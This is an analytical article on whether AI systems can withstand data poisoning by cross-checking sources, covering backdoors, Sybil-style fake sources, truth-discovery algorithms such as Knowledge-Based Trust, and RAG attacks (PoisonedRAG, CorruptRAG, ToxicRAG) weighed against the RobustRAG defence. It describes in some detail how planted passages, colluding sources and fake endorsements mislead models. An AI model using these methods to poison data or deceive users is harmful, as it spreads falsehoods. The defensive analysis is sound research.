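# Whether AI systems can resist poisoned data by cross-checking and correcting themselves

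## How AI data is corrupted, and what agreement between sources proves

Data poisoning means deliberately putting false or harmful material in data that an AI system learns from or looks up. NIST, the US standards agency, lists it among the main classes of attack on generative AI, along with evasion, attacks on privacy and misuse. Language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI search, learn from text that millions of strangers wrote, and many fetch more of it while composing an answer. An attacker who can write on a page that such a system reads may therefore not need to break into anything.

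The obvious defence is to compare sources and accept what several of them support, as journalists do. Corroboration, meaning support for a claim from sources that did not get it from each other, is very strong evidence. But an attacker who can publish one page can usually publish thirty, and those pages can look like independent agreement. Systems that correct themselves face a related problem. Each needs a criterion, meaning a rule, reference or judge that decides what counts as an error, and that criterion may be wrong or someone may have corrupted it.

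### Training and retrieval

Text reaches an AI system by two routes. One is training, which adjusts the model's parameters (the very large set of numbers that determines its output). Developers first train the model on a huge text corpus, much of it from the web (pretraining), and then do a smaller round of training to shape how it behaves (fine-tuning). The trained model does not contain the documents themselves. The effect of a poisoned page is spread across the parameters, so there is no entry to look up and delete.

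The other route is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system fetches relevant documents and then writes from them. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard form. An encoder turns the question and every document in the knowledge base, the store the system consults, into lists of numbers that can be compared for similarity. A retriever picks the few documents most similar to the question, and the model uses them and the question to write an answer. A live web search can replace the stored collection. The model's parameters don't change in either case.

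*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) classifies poisoned training data as persistent and attacks through the prompt as transient. A poisoned document in a knowledge base falls between the two. It can remain there for months and mislead every user whose question retrieves it, but an operator who finds it can remove it in a minute.

The routes also differ in what can be compared. During retrieval, a system has the passages side by side, often with an address and a date, and can check them against each other before it answers. With training data, the comparison has to happen either before training, across a corpus too large for anyone to read, or afterwards, by probing the model's behaviour. The routes are also connected, because a page that a search tool fetches today may be in the crawl used to train next year's model.

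### What an attacker can write to, and why

The least access an attacker can have is the ability to publish, either on their own web page or through a comment, forum post or wiki edit on a site that already has readers and a good reputation. In *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 135 works and found that 42 of the 64 attack papers poison the stored knowledge before retrieval. Only 4 of the 56 defence papers put their main control at that stage, for instance by recording where documents came from or checking them before adding them. Defences at later stages often look for anomalies in the passages the retriever has already chosen, but a false passage that is fluent and relevant may not have any.

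Someone who can add documents directly to the corpus, such as a data supplier or a contributor to a public dataset, does not need a crawler to pick them up. Access to a fine-tuning set is even more useful, because these sets are small and curated, and *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) notes that much less material is needed to shift a model's behaviour at that stage. Large pretraining sets are vulnerable too. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that 250 documents were enough to compromise every size of model tested. Someone can also corrupt the checker, which may be a reference database, a list of trusted sites, or a model that grades other models' output. One altered entry can change the verdict on any number of documents, and the person who alters it may be the checker's legitimate owner.

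The attacker's aim matters as much as their access, because it determines whether there is anything to cross-check. If the aim is to spread a false belief, such as that a dangerous drug is safe in pregnancy, honest documents contradict it, and comparing sources can reveal the conflict. Product promotion is harder to detect this way. Inflated praise for a hiking boot contradicts no reference work, and honest reviews already disagree with one another.

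Comparing sources helps least against a backdoor, a hidden behaviour planted in a model and set off by a particular phrase, called the trigger. The documents that plant it need not say anything false, so no honest source contradicts them. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts backdoors, which leave accuracy on ordinary inputs intact, with attacks meant to do general damage, such as putting wrong labels on training examples. Routine testing reveals general damage but misses a backdoor unless the tester happens to use the trigger. Tran and colleagues describe a similar attack on retrieval, in which the retriever fetches planted documents only when the question contains the trigger.

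### The arithmetic of agreement

So take the case where comparing sources ought to work best, a plain factual claim that several sources report. Bayes' rule gives the weight of their reports, and it is easiest to use with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) calls the odds ratio rule:

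odds after the report = odds before it × (chance of the report if the claim is true ÷ chance of the report if it is false)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose a claim starts with a 1% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 99, and each source reports it with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.05 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is then 16. One report raises the odds to 16 to 99, or a probability of about 14%. If three sources report the claim independently, the odds are multiplied by 16 × 16 × 16, becoming 4,096 to 99, and the probability rises to about 98%.

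If the second and third reports are copies of the first, they would have appeared whether the claim was true or false, so their likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 14%. Their text may be identical to that of independent reports.

Outright copying is the simple case, but more often there is only a small chance that something connects the sources. Suppose there is a 1% chance that one party controls all three and would make the claim whether or not it is true. If the claim is true, the probability of three reports is 0.99 × 0.8³ + 0.01, or about 0.517. If it is false, the probability is 0.99 × 0.05³ + 0.01, or about 0.0101. Nearly all of that 0.0101 comes from the possibility of control, since three honest sources would make the same mistake only about once in 8,000 times. The likelihood ratio drops from 4,096 to about 51, and the probability that the claim is true falls from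 98% to about 34%.

| Reports, all in agreement | Independent | Copies of one report | Independent, but with a 1% chance of common control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 14% | 12% |
| 2 | 72% | 14% | 34% |
| 3 | 98% | 14% | 34% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 14% | 25% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 14% | 11% |

In the last column, further agreement makes the claim less likely to be true. Honest sources miss a true claim one time in five, so agreement among all ten is a sign that somebody arranged it. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, worked through the same effect for police line-ups, using measured error rates for eyewitnesses and starting from even odds of guilt. If one line-up in a hundred is biased towards the suspect, no number of unanimous witnesses can bring the probability of guilt to 95%. If one in ten thousand is biased, the probability peaks at five unanimous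 witnesses and is lower with ten than with three. They cite a precedent from the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which acquitted a defendant whom every judge had condemned.

The decline is hard to use on the open web, where nobody knows how many sources could have reported a claim and stayed silent. The ceiling is more robust, because it would remain even if honest sources never missed a true claim. A 1% chance of common control would then limit the likelihood ratio to 100, so a claim that started at 1% probability could not rise much above 50%. For three sources like those in the example to bring it to 95%, the chance of common control would have to be below about one in 7,000. If anything, the calculation overstates how much agreement proves, because it treats control as equally likely whether the claim is true or false, while people who take control of several sources presumably do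 so mostly to support false claims.

### What independence requires

A second source can add evidence even if it is connected to the first. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked when a layperson should be moved by the number of experts on one side, and his answer also applies to documents. Once X has reported a claim, Y's agreement adds evidence only if Y was more likely to agree with X if the claim is true than if it is false. A guru's blind follower agrees either way, so his agreement adds nothing. The same is true of a follower who agrees only 40% of the time, if that rate is the same for true and false claims. Y's agreement helps when Y had a way to catch X's mistake, such as witnessing the event separately or testing X's report. For example, a newspaper adds evidence if it calls the hospital before running an agency story, but not if it just copies the story.

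Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replied that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. His objection has some merit, because a follower who chose the guru on good grounds gives a stranger some reason to trust the guru. But a reprint bought in bulk reflects no such choice. Zach Barnett's version of the test suits planted text better. It holds that if one could have predicted with certainty that two thinkers would agree, their shared opinion is worth only as much as the opinion of one of them.

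Both tests require knowing how the reports came about, which cannot be determined from the reports alone. Bara (2026) proves this in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* with a small example. Two sources, each right 70% of the time, give the same answer to a question that starts at even odds. The probability that the answer is right is 0.70 if one source copied the other, and about 0.845 if they are independent. A fixed rule that uses only the reports has the same input in both cases, so its estimate must be off by at least 0.07 in one of them. Closer analysis of the text cannot remove this error, though similarity may still be a useful clue about which case is more likely.

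Bara also measured what happens when a system ignores the problem. A small language model read memos about the revenue of fictional companies, and its estimates from a single memo were pooled as if they were independent. The pool's nominal 95% range contained the true figure 94% of the time with one estimate but only 26% of the time with 32, because the range had become much narrower without any new evidence.

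Thirty-two readings of one document can be worth more than one independent reading, because separate readers can catch different things. In Bara's model, m reports with a common origin are worth m ÷ (1 + ρ(m − 1)) independent ones, where ρ is the share of each report's error that they have in common. The memos alone gave a ρ of 0.33, which makes 32 reports worth just under three. But the agents were all copies of one model and tended to misread in the same way. Counting those shared misreadings raises ρ to about 0.81, which makes the 32 reports worth about 1.2. The same problem could affect any design in which several AI agents running on the same model check one another.

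Telling a model to count each source once is a popular remedy for double counting, but it can make the model's answers less accurate. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) uses cases with known exact answers, in which two sources each issued three reports. Counting each source once was exactly right when a source's reports were full duplicates, but it discarded real evidence when their errors were independent. Two strong models, claude-opus-5-5 and gpt-6.1-sol, followed the instruction in all 744 cases with independent errors and ended up further from the correct probability than they had been without it.

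Evidence is mixed on how far models discount copies without being told to. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most of the models it tested discount exact repetitions heavily. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) found less reassuring results with false claims about invented people, about whom models have no prior knowledge. The small model phi4 accepted 21% of the claims after one report and 90% after three identical reprints under different outlets' names. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 93% after a single report, so copies could raise the rate very little. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 76% after three identical copies, not significantly more than after one, but it accepted all of them when the three reports were worded differently. These models are well behind the best of late 2026, and the exact rates will have changed. The Gemini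 2.5 Pro result still matters because an attacker with a paraphrasing tool can get past a model that discounts only identical wording.

Such copying is common in ordinary news, even without an attacker. In a sample of 200,000 English articles, Metales and colleagues linked 18.9% to a near-copy at another outlet, mostly through news agencies, common ownership and syndication. Their text-matching detector found 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the versions reworded by a language model. A second detector, which measures how many names and figures in a report are new, caught 91% of rewrites by the language model phi4 but only 17% of cases where journalists had reworked a common source by hand.

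### Fake identities

An attacker can win a vote among sources by posing as many parties, without copying anyone. This is known as a Sybil attack, after a book about a woman with multiple personalities. The computer scientist John Douceur analysed it in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) for peer-to-peer networks, where strangers' computers store files or do calculations for each other. Such networks guard against bad participants by giving the same job to several machines and comparing the results, but this fails if one machine is posing as all of them.

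Douceur separates entities, the real participants, from identities, the names they present. A newcomer to the network sees only identities. It can rely on a trusted authority to certify that each belongs to a different entity, test them itself, or accept the word of identities it has already admitted. Without the authority, the only direct test is to demand something that one entity could not do alone, such as solving many hard puzzles at once. This only limits the number of fake identities to what the attacker's resources can support. An attacker with a thousand times the resources of the weakest honest member can pass as a thousand members. If the identities are tested one after another, there is no such limit, because the attacker can reuse the same resources for each one.

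Vouching works no better. If five accepted members must vouch for each newcomer, an attacker who holds five accepted identities can vouch for any number of others.

Counting websites has the same weakness. Unless a trusted party verifies identities or each one takes resources to create, a count of sources measures only the number of accounts. On the web, a new account takes a domain name and some generated text. Metales and colleagues found that Llama 3.2, another small model, came close to counting sources this way. It accepted none of the lies when three identical reports carried one outlet's name, but 71% when the same reports carried the names of three different, invented outlets.

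A more careful count treats all copies of a report as one source. One simulated system tried to group copies this way and accepted a claim once two groups supported it. It let in 57% of the lies that arrived as one report and ten copies. A detector that finds 92% of copies has about a 57% chance of missing at least one of the ten, and every missed copy counts as a new source, so the attacker gains by adding copies. The rule also rejected half of the true claims, because they came from only one source. It could not stop two outlets that agreed on a lie and wrote it up separately, because there was no copy to detect. Defences that take a vote over retrieved passages avoid some of these problems by assuming a limit on how many passages the attacker wrote, but something outside the vote has to enforce that limit.

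In practice that something is usually an authority, often one that nobody has identified as an authority. Douceur's example is a storage system that told machines apart by their network addresses and so relied, largely unnoticed, on the body that assigns addresses. An AI system that favours established outlets or highly ranked pages likewise relies on whoever drew up the list or runs the ranking. Records of where each document came from would help, but Bara points out that participants can falsify them, and that two documents with no recorded ancestor in common may still share an unrecorded one.

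### Three meanings of self-correction

People use "self-correction" for at least three procedures. All of them revise data, beliefs or answers without a person fixing each error, but they fail in different ways.

Correction sometimes means cleaning the data. Software removes suspicious documents before training, or gives them less weight during it. It identifies them by statistical oddities, conflicts with a reference work, or comparison with a small set of examples that somebody has certified as clean. If the criterion is biased, the filter also removes honest documents, and nothing in the trained model shows what is missing. The share of honest documents that a filter wrongly rejects is its false-positive rate.

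Self-correction can also mean revising an answer. The model drafts a reply, checks it using retrieved passages, a tool or its own review, and rewrites it. A bad check affects only that answer, unless somebody saves it. Such checks are unreliable when the checker shares the model's errors. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* found that models adopt an outside error more readily when it matches a wrong answer they already rated as plausible. A second model with the same training history is likely to supply such errors.

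In the most ambitious version, a system collects or generates claims, a judge approves some of them, and the system retrains on those. Mistakes accumulate because a lie that the judge approves becomes part of the model's parameters, where it is no longer shown alongside conflicting passages. Metales and colleagues simulated this with a small model that learned from a stream of news reports in which a quarter of the distinct claims were lies. When the judge, Llama 3.2, was given every copy of the reports, lies made up 41% of what it approved for training. Giving it only one report from each detected group of copies reduced the share to 33%, which was still worse than training on everything without a judge.

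## Google's Knowledge-Based Trust: rating websites by cross-checking their facts

*Knowledge-Based Trust*, by Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google (2015), proposed judging websites by their content. Search engines have traditionally relied on outside signals, such as the links that point to a page. These mostly measure popularity, so a gossip site can score well even if its facts are unreliable. The paper defined a site's trustworthiness as the probability that a fact it gives is correct. The researchers estimated this for 5.6 million websites, mainly by comparing each site's facts with those on other sites.

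### Turning pages into claims

A program can compare two dates of birth more easily than two articles, so the first step was to break pages into triples, each made of a subject, a predicate and an object, such as (Barack Obama, nationality, USA). The extraction software came from an earlier Google project, *Knowledge Vault* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2014), which had used it to collect 1.6 billion candidate triples from text, page layouts, tables and webmasters' annotations. Only 271 million of them had an estimated probability of being true above 90%, and about a third of those were not already in Freebase, the collaboratively edited database the project used as its reference.

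Knowledge Vault combined evidence from the web with an estimate of how likely each triple was given what Freebase already contained. For example, the extractors gave a probability of only 0.14 that the hockey player Barry Richter had attended the University of Wisconsin-Madison. Freebase recorded that he grew up in Madison, which raised the figure to 0.61. This check is useful against absurd claims, but it would also raise the probability of a plausible lie.

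For Knowledge-Based Trust, the team used a larger collection from July 2014, with 2.8 billion triples from more than 2 billion pages.

### The truth-discovery loop

Deciding which of several conflicting sources to believe is known as truth discovery, and the iterative approach to it goes back to TruthFinder, an algorithm that Xiaoxin Yin, Jiawei Han and Philip Yu published in 2007. The problem is circular. Anyone who knew which sources were accurate could pick out the true claims, and anyone who knew the true claims could rate the sources, but at the start nobody knows either. The algorithm guesses and then improves the guess:

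1. Give every source a starting accuracy. The default in Knowledge-Based Trust was 0.8.
2. Score each answer to a question by adding up the weights of the sources that back it. More accurate sources have more weight.
3. Convert the scores into probabilities, and set each source's accuracy to the average probability of the claims it makes.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, derived the weight that Knowledge-Based Trust later used. Suppose a question has one true answer and n false ones. A source with accuracy A gives the true answer with probability A, and otherwise picks one of the false answers at random, so it gives any particular false answer with probability (1 − A)/n. Dividing the first probability by the second gives a likelihood ratio, and taking its logarithm means that votes can be added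 up:

weight = ln(nA / (1 − A))

If a question has ten possible false answers, two sources of accuracy 0.9 that give the true answer can outweigh three sources of accuracy 0.6 that agree on a false one. Each of the more accurate sources has a weight of 4.5 and each of the others has a weight of 2.7, so the true answer scores 9.0 and the false one 8.1. The true answer is then assigned a probability of about 71%. If a fourth source of accuracy 0.6 repeats the false answer, its score rises to 10.8 and its probability to 86%.

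The next round then rewards the liars. Suppose each source makes ten claims, and the probabilities of the other nine stay at their starting average. The accuracies and scores change as follows:

| Round | Accuracy of the two honest sources | Accuracy of the four liars | Score of the truth | Score of the lie | Probability given to the lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 9.0 | 10.8 | 86% |
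| 2 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 7.7 | 11.3 | 97% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 7.5 | 11.5 | 98% |

The damage spreads to other questions. Using the accuracies from the third round, three of the liars would outvote the two honest sources by 8.6 to 7.5, whereas previously it took four liars.

The formula overrates sources that coordinate their lies, because it assumes that sources make mistakes at random. Four sources that erred independently would probably give different wrong answers, so the algorithm treats agreement among four sources as strong evidence of truth. This effect grows with the number of possible wrong answers. With n = 100 instead of 10, three sources of accuracy 0.6 beat the two good sources straight away, by 15.0 to 13.6.

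Questions that few sources discuss are even easier to corrupt. If only one source makes a claim and no other source contradicts it, the claim's probability equals that source's accuracy, whatever n is. If a second source makes the same claim and both have an accuracy of 0.6, the probability rises from 60% to 96% (with n = 10). So the method discounts uncorroborated claims, but one colluding source is enough to remove most of the discount.

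### Misread pages and false pages

Most of the errors in Google's data came from the extraction software, which misread pages far more often than the pages themselves were wrong. A rating system that ignored this would lower the ratings of accurate sites because of the software's mistakes.

*Knowledge-Based Trust* illustrates its solution with eight web pages and five programs that extract facts from them. Four of the pages give Obama's nationality as American, two give it as Kenyan, and two don't mention it. Several programs misread some of the pages. If every combination of program and page counts as a source, the vote is tied, 12 for the USA and 12 for Kenya.

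The model therefore estimates what each page states before it estimates what is true. For every program, it uses the rate at which the program finds facts that are on the page and the rate at which it reports facts that aren't. A program that rarely invents facts gets a large positive vote when it reports one, and a program that rarely misses facts gets a large negative vote when it reports nothing. The worst of the five programs gets a vote of zero either way. Combining these votes recovers the real contents of the pages. With four pages against two, the USA then has a probability of 99.5%, even if every page has an accuracy of only 0.6.

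A second refinement let the system pool small pages with others from the same website, because about 74% of web addresses yielded fewer than five triples, too few to rate a page. Pooling makes statistical sense, but it would also let a short planted page on a good site share that site's rating.

### How well the ratings worked

The team tested the method on 1.3 billion automatically labeled triples, 11.5% of which were labeled true. Most labels came from Freebase. A triple counted as true if Freebase contained it, and as false if Freebase listed a different value for the same subject and attribute. The other labels came from simple rules, such as one that rejected any triple giving an athlete's weight as over 1,000 pounds.

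The measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 when a system ranks every true triple above every false one. When all sources started with the default accuracy, the new model scored 0.44 and the older one, which did not separate the two kinds of error, scored 0.45. When the starting accuracies came from how often each source agreed with Freebase, the scores rose to 0.69 and 0.63. Using Freebase as a trusted reference made far more difference than modeling errors better. Some of the gain may only reflect sources' continued agreement with Freebase, which also provided most of the answers used for scoring. In *Knowledge Vault*, human raters had checked a sample of triples against their own research. The chance that the system would rank a random true triple above a random false one was 96% by Freebase's labels but 87% by the raters'.

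The team also checked ten triples from each of 100 random websites with trust scores above 0.9, and judged 85 of the sites trustworthy. Most of the other 15 failed because their facts were trivial, and none failed because its facts were wrong. One site about Hindi films, for example, mainly supplied the fact that the films were in Hindi. Only 20 of the 85 trustworthy sites scored above 0.5 on PageRank, Google's measure of a page's importance based on the pages that link to it. The team also looked at 15 well-known gossip sites. Fourteen were in the top 15% of websites by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half by trust score.

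This is decent evidence that the method can tell careful websites from careless ones. It is little evidence of how the method handles deception, since none of the tests included an attacker. The trivial facts are a concern because a site could publish thousands of obvious truths to earn a high score, then use that score to support one lie.

### Finding copies by their mistakes

The calculation also treated every website as independent. Dong and colleagues knew that many sites copy data from others, but considered detecting this across billions of sources an open problem. Knowledge Vault had used a crude safeguard, counting each triple only once per domain name. A blogger could no longer add weight to a claim by repeating it on a hundred pages of one site, but someone who owned a hundred domains could still have it counted a hundred times.

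A better method already existed for smaller collections. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava had noticed that shared errors are much better evidence of copying than shared truths. If two students both write that Canberra is the capital of Australia, they may both know it. If they both name the same wrong town and then make the same three other mistakes, one of them probably copied from the other.

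The size of the difference follows from their formulas. Suppose sources are wrong 20% of the time, each question has 100 possible false answers, and a copier takes 80% of its answers from the other source. If two sources give the same false answer, the odds that one copied the other rise about 400-fold. A shared true answer raises them only 1.2-fold, and a disagreement cuts them to a fifth.

The algorithm then reduces a suspected copier's vote without removing it, because a copier may have checked some of what it copied. With the settings above, a source that certainly copies from another keeps a fifth of a vote. As with accuracy, the reasoning is circular, because finding the copiers depends on knowing which answers are false, and vice versa. The algorithm has to account for copying from the start. Otherwise a source with many copies wins the first round, and the algorithm then treats its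 mistakes as true answers that the sources share, which hides the copying.

Dong and colleagues tested the approach on author lists for 1,263 computer-science books from 877 online bookshops, and checked 100 of the books against their covers. A plain majority vote got 71% of the author lists right. Weighting shops by accuracy raised this to 79%, detecting copies without weighting raised it to 83%, and doing both raised it to 87%. In simulations where most sources were copiers, weighting by accuracy without detecting copies did worse than a plain vote, because the copied sources agreed with each other and so were rated as accurate.

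### Sources that behave well until it matters

The same work includes an early simulation of deliberate falsification. It had 25 ordinary sources, only five of them independent, and a group of colluders who all gave the same false answer to a chosen question. One colluder led the group and the others copied it. When they copied everything, even 1,000 colluders could not overturn a single true answer. When the leader was wrong half the time and the others copied 80% of its answers, filling in the rest at random, it took about 500 colluders to overturn one.

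But if the leader was right about everything except the chosen question, and the others again copied 80%, four colluders were enough for the lie to win. Their accuracy gave their votes a high weight. The lie was the only error they planned to share, and once it had won, the algorithm counted it as correct.

Such colluders did much worse when they attacked several questions at once, needing more than 700 sources to overturn five true answers. This protects against wholesale falsification, but an attacker may need to plant only one false claim about one drug or company. Other strategies scaled better. When the leader was wrong half the time and the others copied only half of its answers, six colluders could overturn one answer, and 100 or fewer could overturn 50.

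*Attack under Disguise* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2018) later showed how an attacker could choose when to behave well. It studied crowdsourcing, in which several paid workers label the same picture or text and a program combines their labels. The program used the Dawid-Skene model, which estimates each worker's reliability in much the same iterative way as Knowledge-Based Trust. A saboteur who always contradicts the other workers soon gets a low reliability score and loses all influence. The attack therefore has malicious workers agree with the majority on items where they could not change the result, and save their false labels for items where the vote is close. Agreeing with the majority raises their reliability scores, which gives their false labels more weight.

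Miao and colleagues assumed that the attacker can see everyone else's labels. That would be hard in a private labelling job, but on the open web anyone can read what other sources have published.

*Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) extended this work to numerical answers, such as a rating of how positive a text is. Attackers who made up 10% of the workers could substantially increase the error on items they chose. That 10% can supply a much larger share of the answers on a single item. In one dataset, 38 workers rated 700 documents, and each document received ten ratings. Four added malicious workers would be about 10% of the workforce, but if they all rated the same document, they would supply four of its 14 ratings.

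Fang and colleagues also proposed two defences. One divides the workers on each item into groups, takes a weighted average within each group, and uses the median of those averages, so a few extreme answers can spoil only the groups that contain them. The other estimates how much each worker influences the results and removes those who look malicious. Both substantially reduced the errors that the attacks caused. However, the median stops helping once the attacker has workers in most of the groups, which fake identities make possible. Removing influential workers risks removing honest experts, who may also be unusually influential when they are right and most others are wrong.

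A trusted reference such as Freebase offers some protection, because sources that contradict it start with low ratings. But it cannot help detect a source that is false only about facts the reference doesn't cover. Freebase had many such gaps. It listed no place of birth for 71% of the people in it and no nationality for 75%.

### After 2015

Press reports treated Knowledge-Based Trust as a forthcoming change to Google's search results, but a Google spokesperson told Communications of the ACM that it was research and that the company had no specific plans to put it into products. Search Engine Roundtable (2015) reported in March that Google's John Mueller had also said the company was not using it to rank pages.

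The wider idea of building a knowledge base by weighing millions of websites did not catch on either. *Generations of Knowledge Graphs* (2023), a retrospective on the field, lists knowledge fusion among the techniques that industry has not widely adopted. Companies mostly choose a few authoritative sources in advance and combine them. These sources conflict too rarely to need knowledge fusion.

Language models have revived interest in truth discovery, partly because they can extract claims from ordinary prose without hand-built programs. *Single and Multi Truth Data Fusion using Large Language Models* (2026) compares them with voting and several classical algorithms, on data that include bookshop author lists and flight times from 38 sources. One of the classical algorithms estimates each source's accuracy separately for each subject area. This should make it harder for a source to earn trust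 with film trivia and use it to support a medical claim, but the source could still earn that trust with accurate medical facts. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) applies truth discovery to AI agents that give conflicting answers, and allows for dependence between them. Copy detection is useful there because similar models tend to share mistakes.

Systems that answer from retrieved documents don't necessarily rate their sources. *ConflictScore* (2026), a method for measuring how language models handle conflicting evidence, treats every document equally, whether it is an authoritative reference or a conspiracy site. The paper also reports a small experiment in which a model judged how trustworthy each retrieved document was before rewriting its answer. The score of the model gpt-oss-20b on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, rose from 85.03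 to 85.19, a gain that is hard to distinguish from chance. A model that judges a document this way has much less evidence than Knowledge-Based Trust, which had a record of how often each site had been right about other things.

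## PoisonedRAG and RobustRAG: planted passages and answers by vote

A system that treats all retrieved passages alike is easy to mislead. The best-known demonstration is PoisonedRAG, an attack that Wei Zou and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. The attacker chooses a question and a false answer to it, then adds passages to the knowledge base. One part of each passage resembles the question, so that the retriever will select the passage. The other part, written by a language model, states the false answer as fact, so that the model answering the question will use it instead of what the other passages contain.

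*Architecture Matters* (Korn, 2026) reports that five planted passages per question gave an attack success rate (the share of test questions on which the system does what the attacker wanted) of over 90%. But the system retrieved only five passages per question, so the planted ones could take every place. Using the released passages for 100 questions, *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) found that on average 4.79 of the top five passages were planted. For 86 questions all five were, which left the model with nothing to compare them with. The 90% figure is therefore a poor measure of how models handle conflicting evidence.

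### Attacks with a single passage

CorruptRAG, a later attack by Baolei Zhang and colleagues, needs only one planted passage. The passage describes the true answer as outdated and presents the false one as the latest finding. This makes cross-checking harder because the passage explains why other sources disagree with it. If an answer really had changed recently, many older pages would still give the old one, so a reader who believes the planted passage has no reason to count those pages against it. Korn gives the attack's original success rates on Natural Questions, a standard set of search questions, as 95% and 97% for its two versions.

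*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a more elaborate story, told in a single document. The document acknowledges the accepted answer, invents events that overturned it, and then lists institutions that supposedly endorse the new one, 15 of them by default. This is a fake-identity attack inside one document. All 15 endorsements come from the same unverified page, so they are no stronger evidence than the page itself, but a model that reads them as a consensus may give them much more weight.

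The attack succeeded on 61% to 91% of questions, depending on the question set and on which of four small models answered. On Natural Questions it succeeded 86% to 91% of the time, compared with 30% to 46% for PoisonedRAG when limited to one passage per question. PoisonedRAG's passages reached the top of the search results far more often, which suggests that a passage's content mattered more than its rank. The number of invented institutions seemed to matter little, since success varied only slightly between 5 and 25 of them, and the invented events may explain most of the attack's success.

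These tests were easier for the attacker than a real search would be. For Natural Questions, Lu and colleagues added 100 planted documents to a collection with fewer than 130 honest passages, although the full collection has about 2.7 million. They also did not test any defences.

### How RobustRAG votes

When a model reads all its passages together, a planted one can discredit the rest. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, prevent this by keeping the passages apart. Their defence, RobustRAG, works as follows:

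1. Divide the retrieved passages into groups. In the main tests there were ten passages, each in a group of its own.
2. Have the model answer the question from each group separately, or reply that it doesn't know.
3. Pick out the keywords in each answer, and count each keyword once per answer, however often the answer repeats it.
4. Keep the keywords that appear in enough answers. For short factual questions the threshold is three answers or a fifth of all the answers given, whichever is lower. Replies of "I don't know" don't count.
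5. Have the model answer the question again using only the surviving keywords, without the passages.

Counting keywords makes it possible to compare free-text answers, which rarely match exactly. "The Danube" and "Vienna lies on the Danube" are the same answer, but a program that compared whole sentences would treat them as different. Counting each keyword only once per answer limits the attacker, because a planted passage can add at most one to any keyword's count.

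That limit makes certified robustness possible, which is a proof that an answer stays right whatever an attacker writes in a stated number of documents. Suppose the question is which river flows through Vienna, the system retrieves ten passages, and the attacker can plant one. The planted passage pushes out the lowest-ranked honest one. Of the nine honest passages left, six lead to "Danube", two lead to "I don't know", and one leads to "Wien", the name of a small tributary. If the planted passage also produces an answer, there are eight answers, not counting "I don't know". A fifth of eight is 1.6, so a keyword must appear in at least two answers to survive.

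"Danube" already has six answers and the attacker cannot remove any, so it stays. "Rhine", or any other word missing from the honest answers, can get only one, so it is dropped. "Wien" has one, and the attacker can raise it to two. The final prompt therefore contains either "Danube" alone or "Danube" and "Wien". A tester can run the model on both prompts, using a setting where the same prompt always gives the same output. If the model answers correctly both times, no single planted passage can make the answer wrong.

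Each borderline word doubles the number of combinations to test, so three would require eight prompts. Above 15, Xiang and colleagues give up and count the question as uncertified. The proof also needs enough genuine passages that contain an answer. If only four of the nine had contained one, the planted passage would make five, the threshold would fall to one, and any word the attacker chose would pass it.

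The proof is simpler for multiple-choice questions. The system takes a majority vote, and an attacker cannot change the winner if it leads by at least two votes among the nine honest passages. For longer texts, another version of RobustRAG adds up the next-word probabilities from each group, and an attacker can shift that sum only by a limited amount.

### What the certificate is worth

Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG on 100 questions about recent news from RealtimeQA, with passages from Google Search. Using RobustRAG, the small model Mistral-7B answered 71% correctly without an attack, and 38% were certified against one planted passage. With ordinary retrieval, it answered 69% correctly and none were certified. In the multiple-choice version, the certified share was 71%, so most of the difficulty seems to come from combining free text.

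The 38% is a minimum. The system may still answer a question without a certificate correctly under every attack that anyone actually tries, and when the researchers planted false passages, it answered 72% of the questions correctly. Certificates can be computed only for test questions, because the computation requires the correct answer and knowledge of which passages are honest. A working system therefore cannot certify a particular reply for a user.

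The paper's headline result is that the defence cut attack success from over 90% to about 10%. The figures over 90% come from prompt injection, in which the planted passage contains instructions to the model instead of a false claim. When the passage contained a false claim, the attack succeeded on 37% to 80% of short-answer questions without the defence and 3% to 15% with it. That is still a large improvement, especially since the defence changes only how the model reads the passages.

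Voting works only if the useful honest passages outnumber the planted ones. Xiang and colleagues point out that otherwise even a person could not answer reliably from the passages alone. When five of the ten passages were planted, the certified share fell to zero. If PoisonedRAG fills all five places, a vote will produce the false answer.

RobustRAG therefore relies on the search engine to keep the number of planted passages low. The researchers argue that an attacker is unlikely to control most of the top results. This is reasonable for a popular question but less so for a data void, a question with few reliable pages, where the main source may be a single page that anyone can edit.

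Separating the passages also lowers accuracy when the answer depends on more than one of them. Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RAGSentinel*, tested RobustRAG on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from different articles. With no attack, it answered 55% to 57% correctly, depending on the model, compared with 71% to 76% for ordinary retrieval. One planted PoisonedRAG passage still succeeded on 23% to 34% of the questions. Putting the passages in larger groups lets the model combine more of them, but one planted passage can then corrupt the answer from its whole group.

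### One attack on four designs

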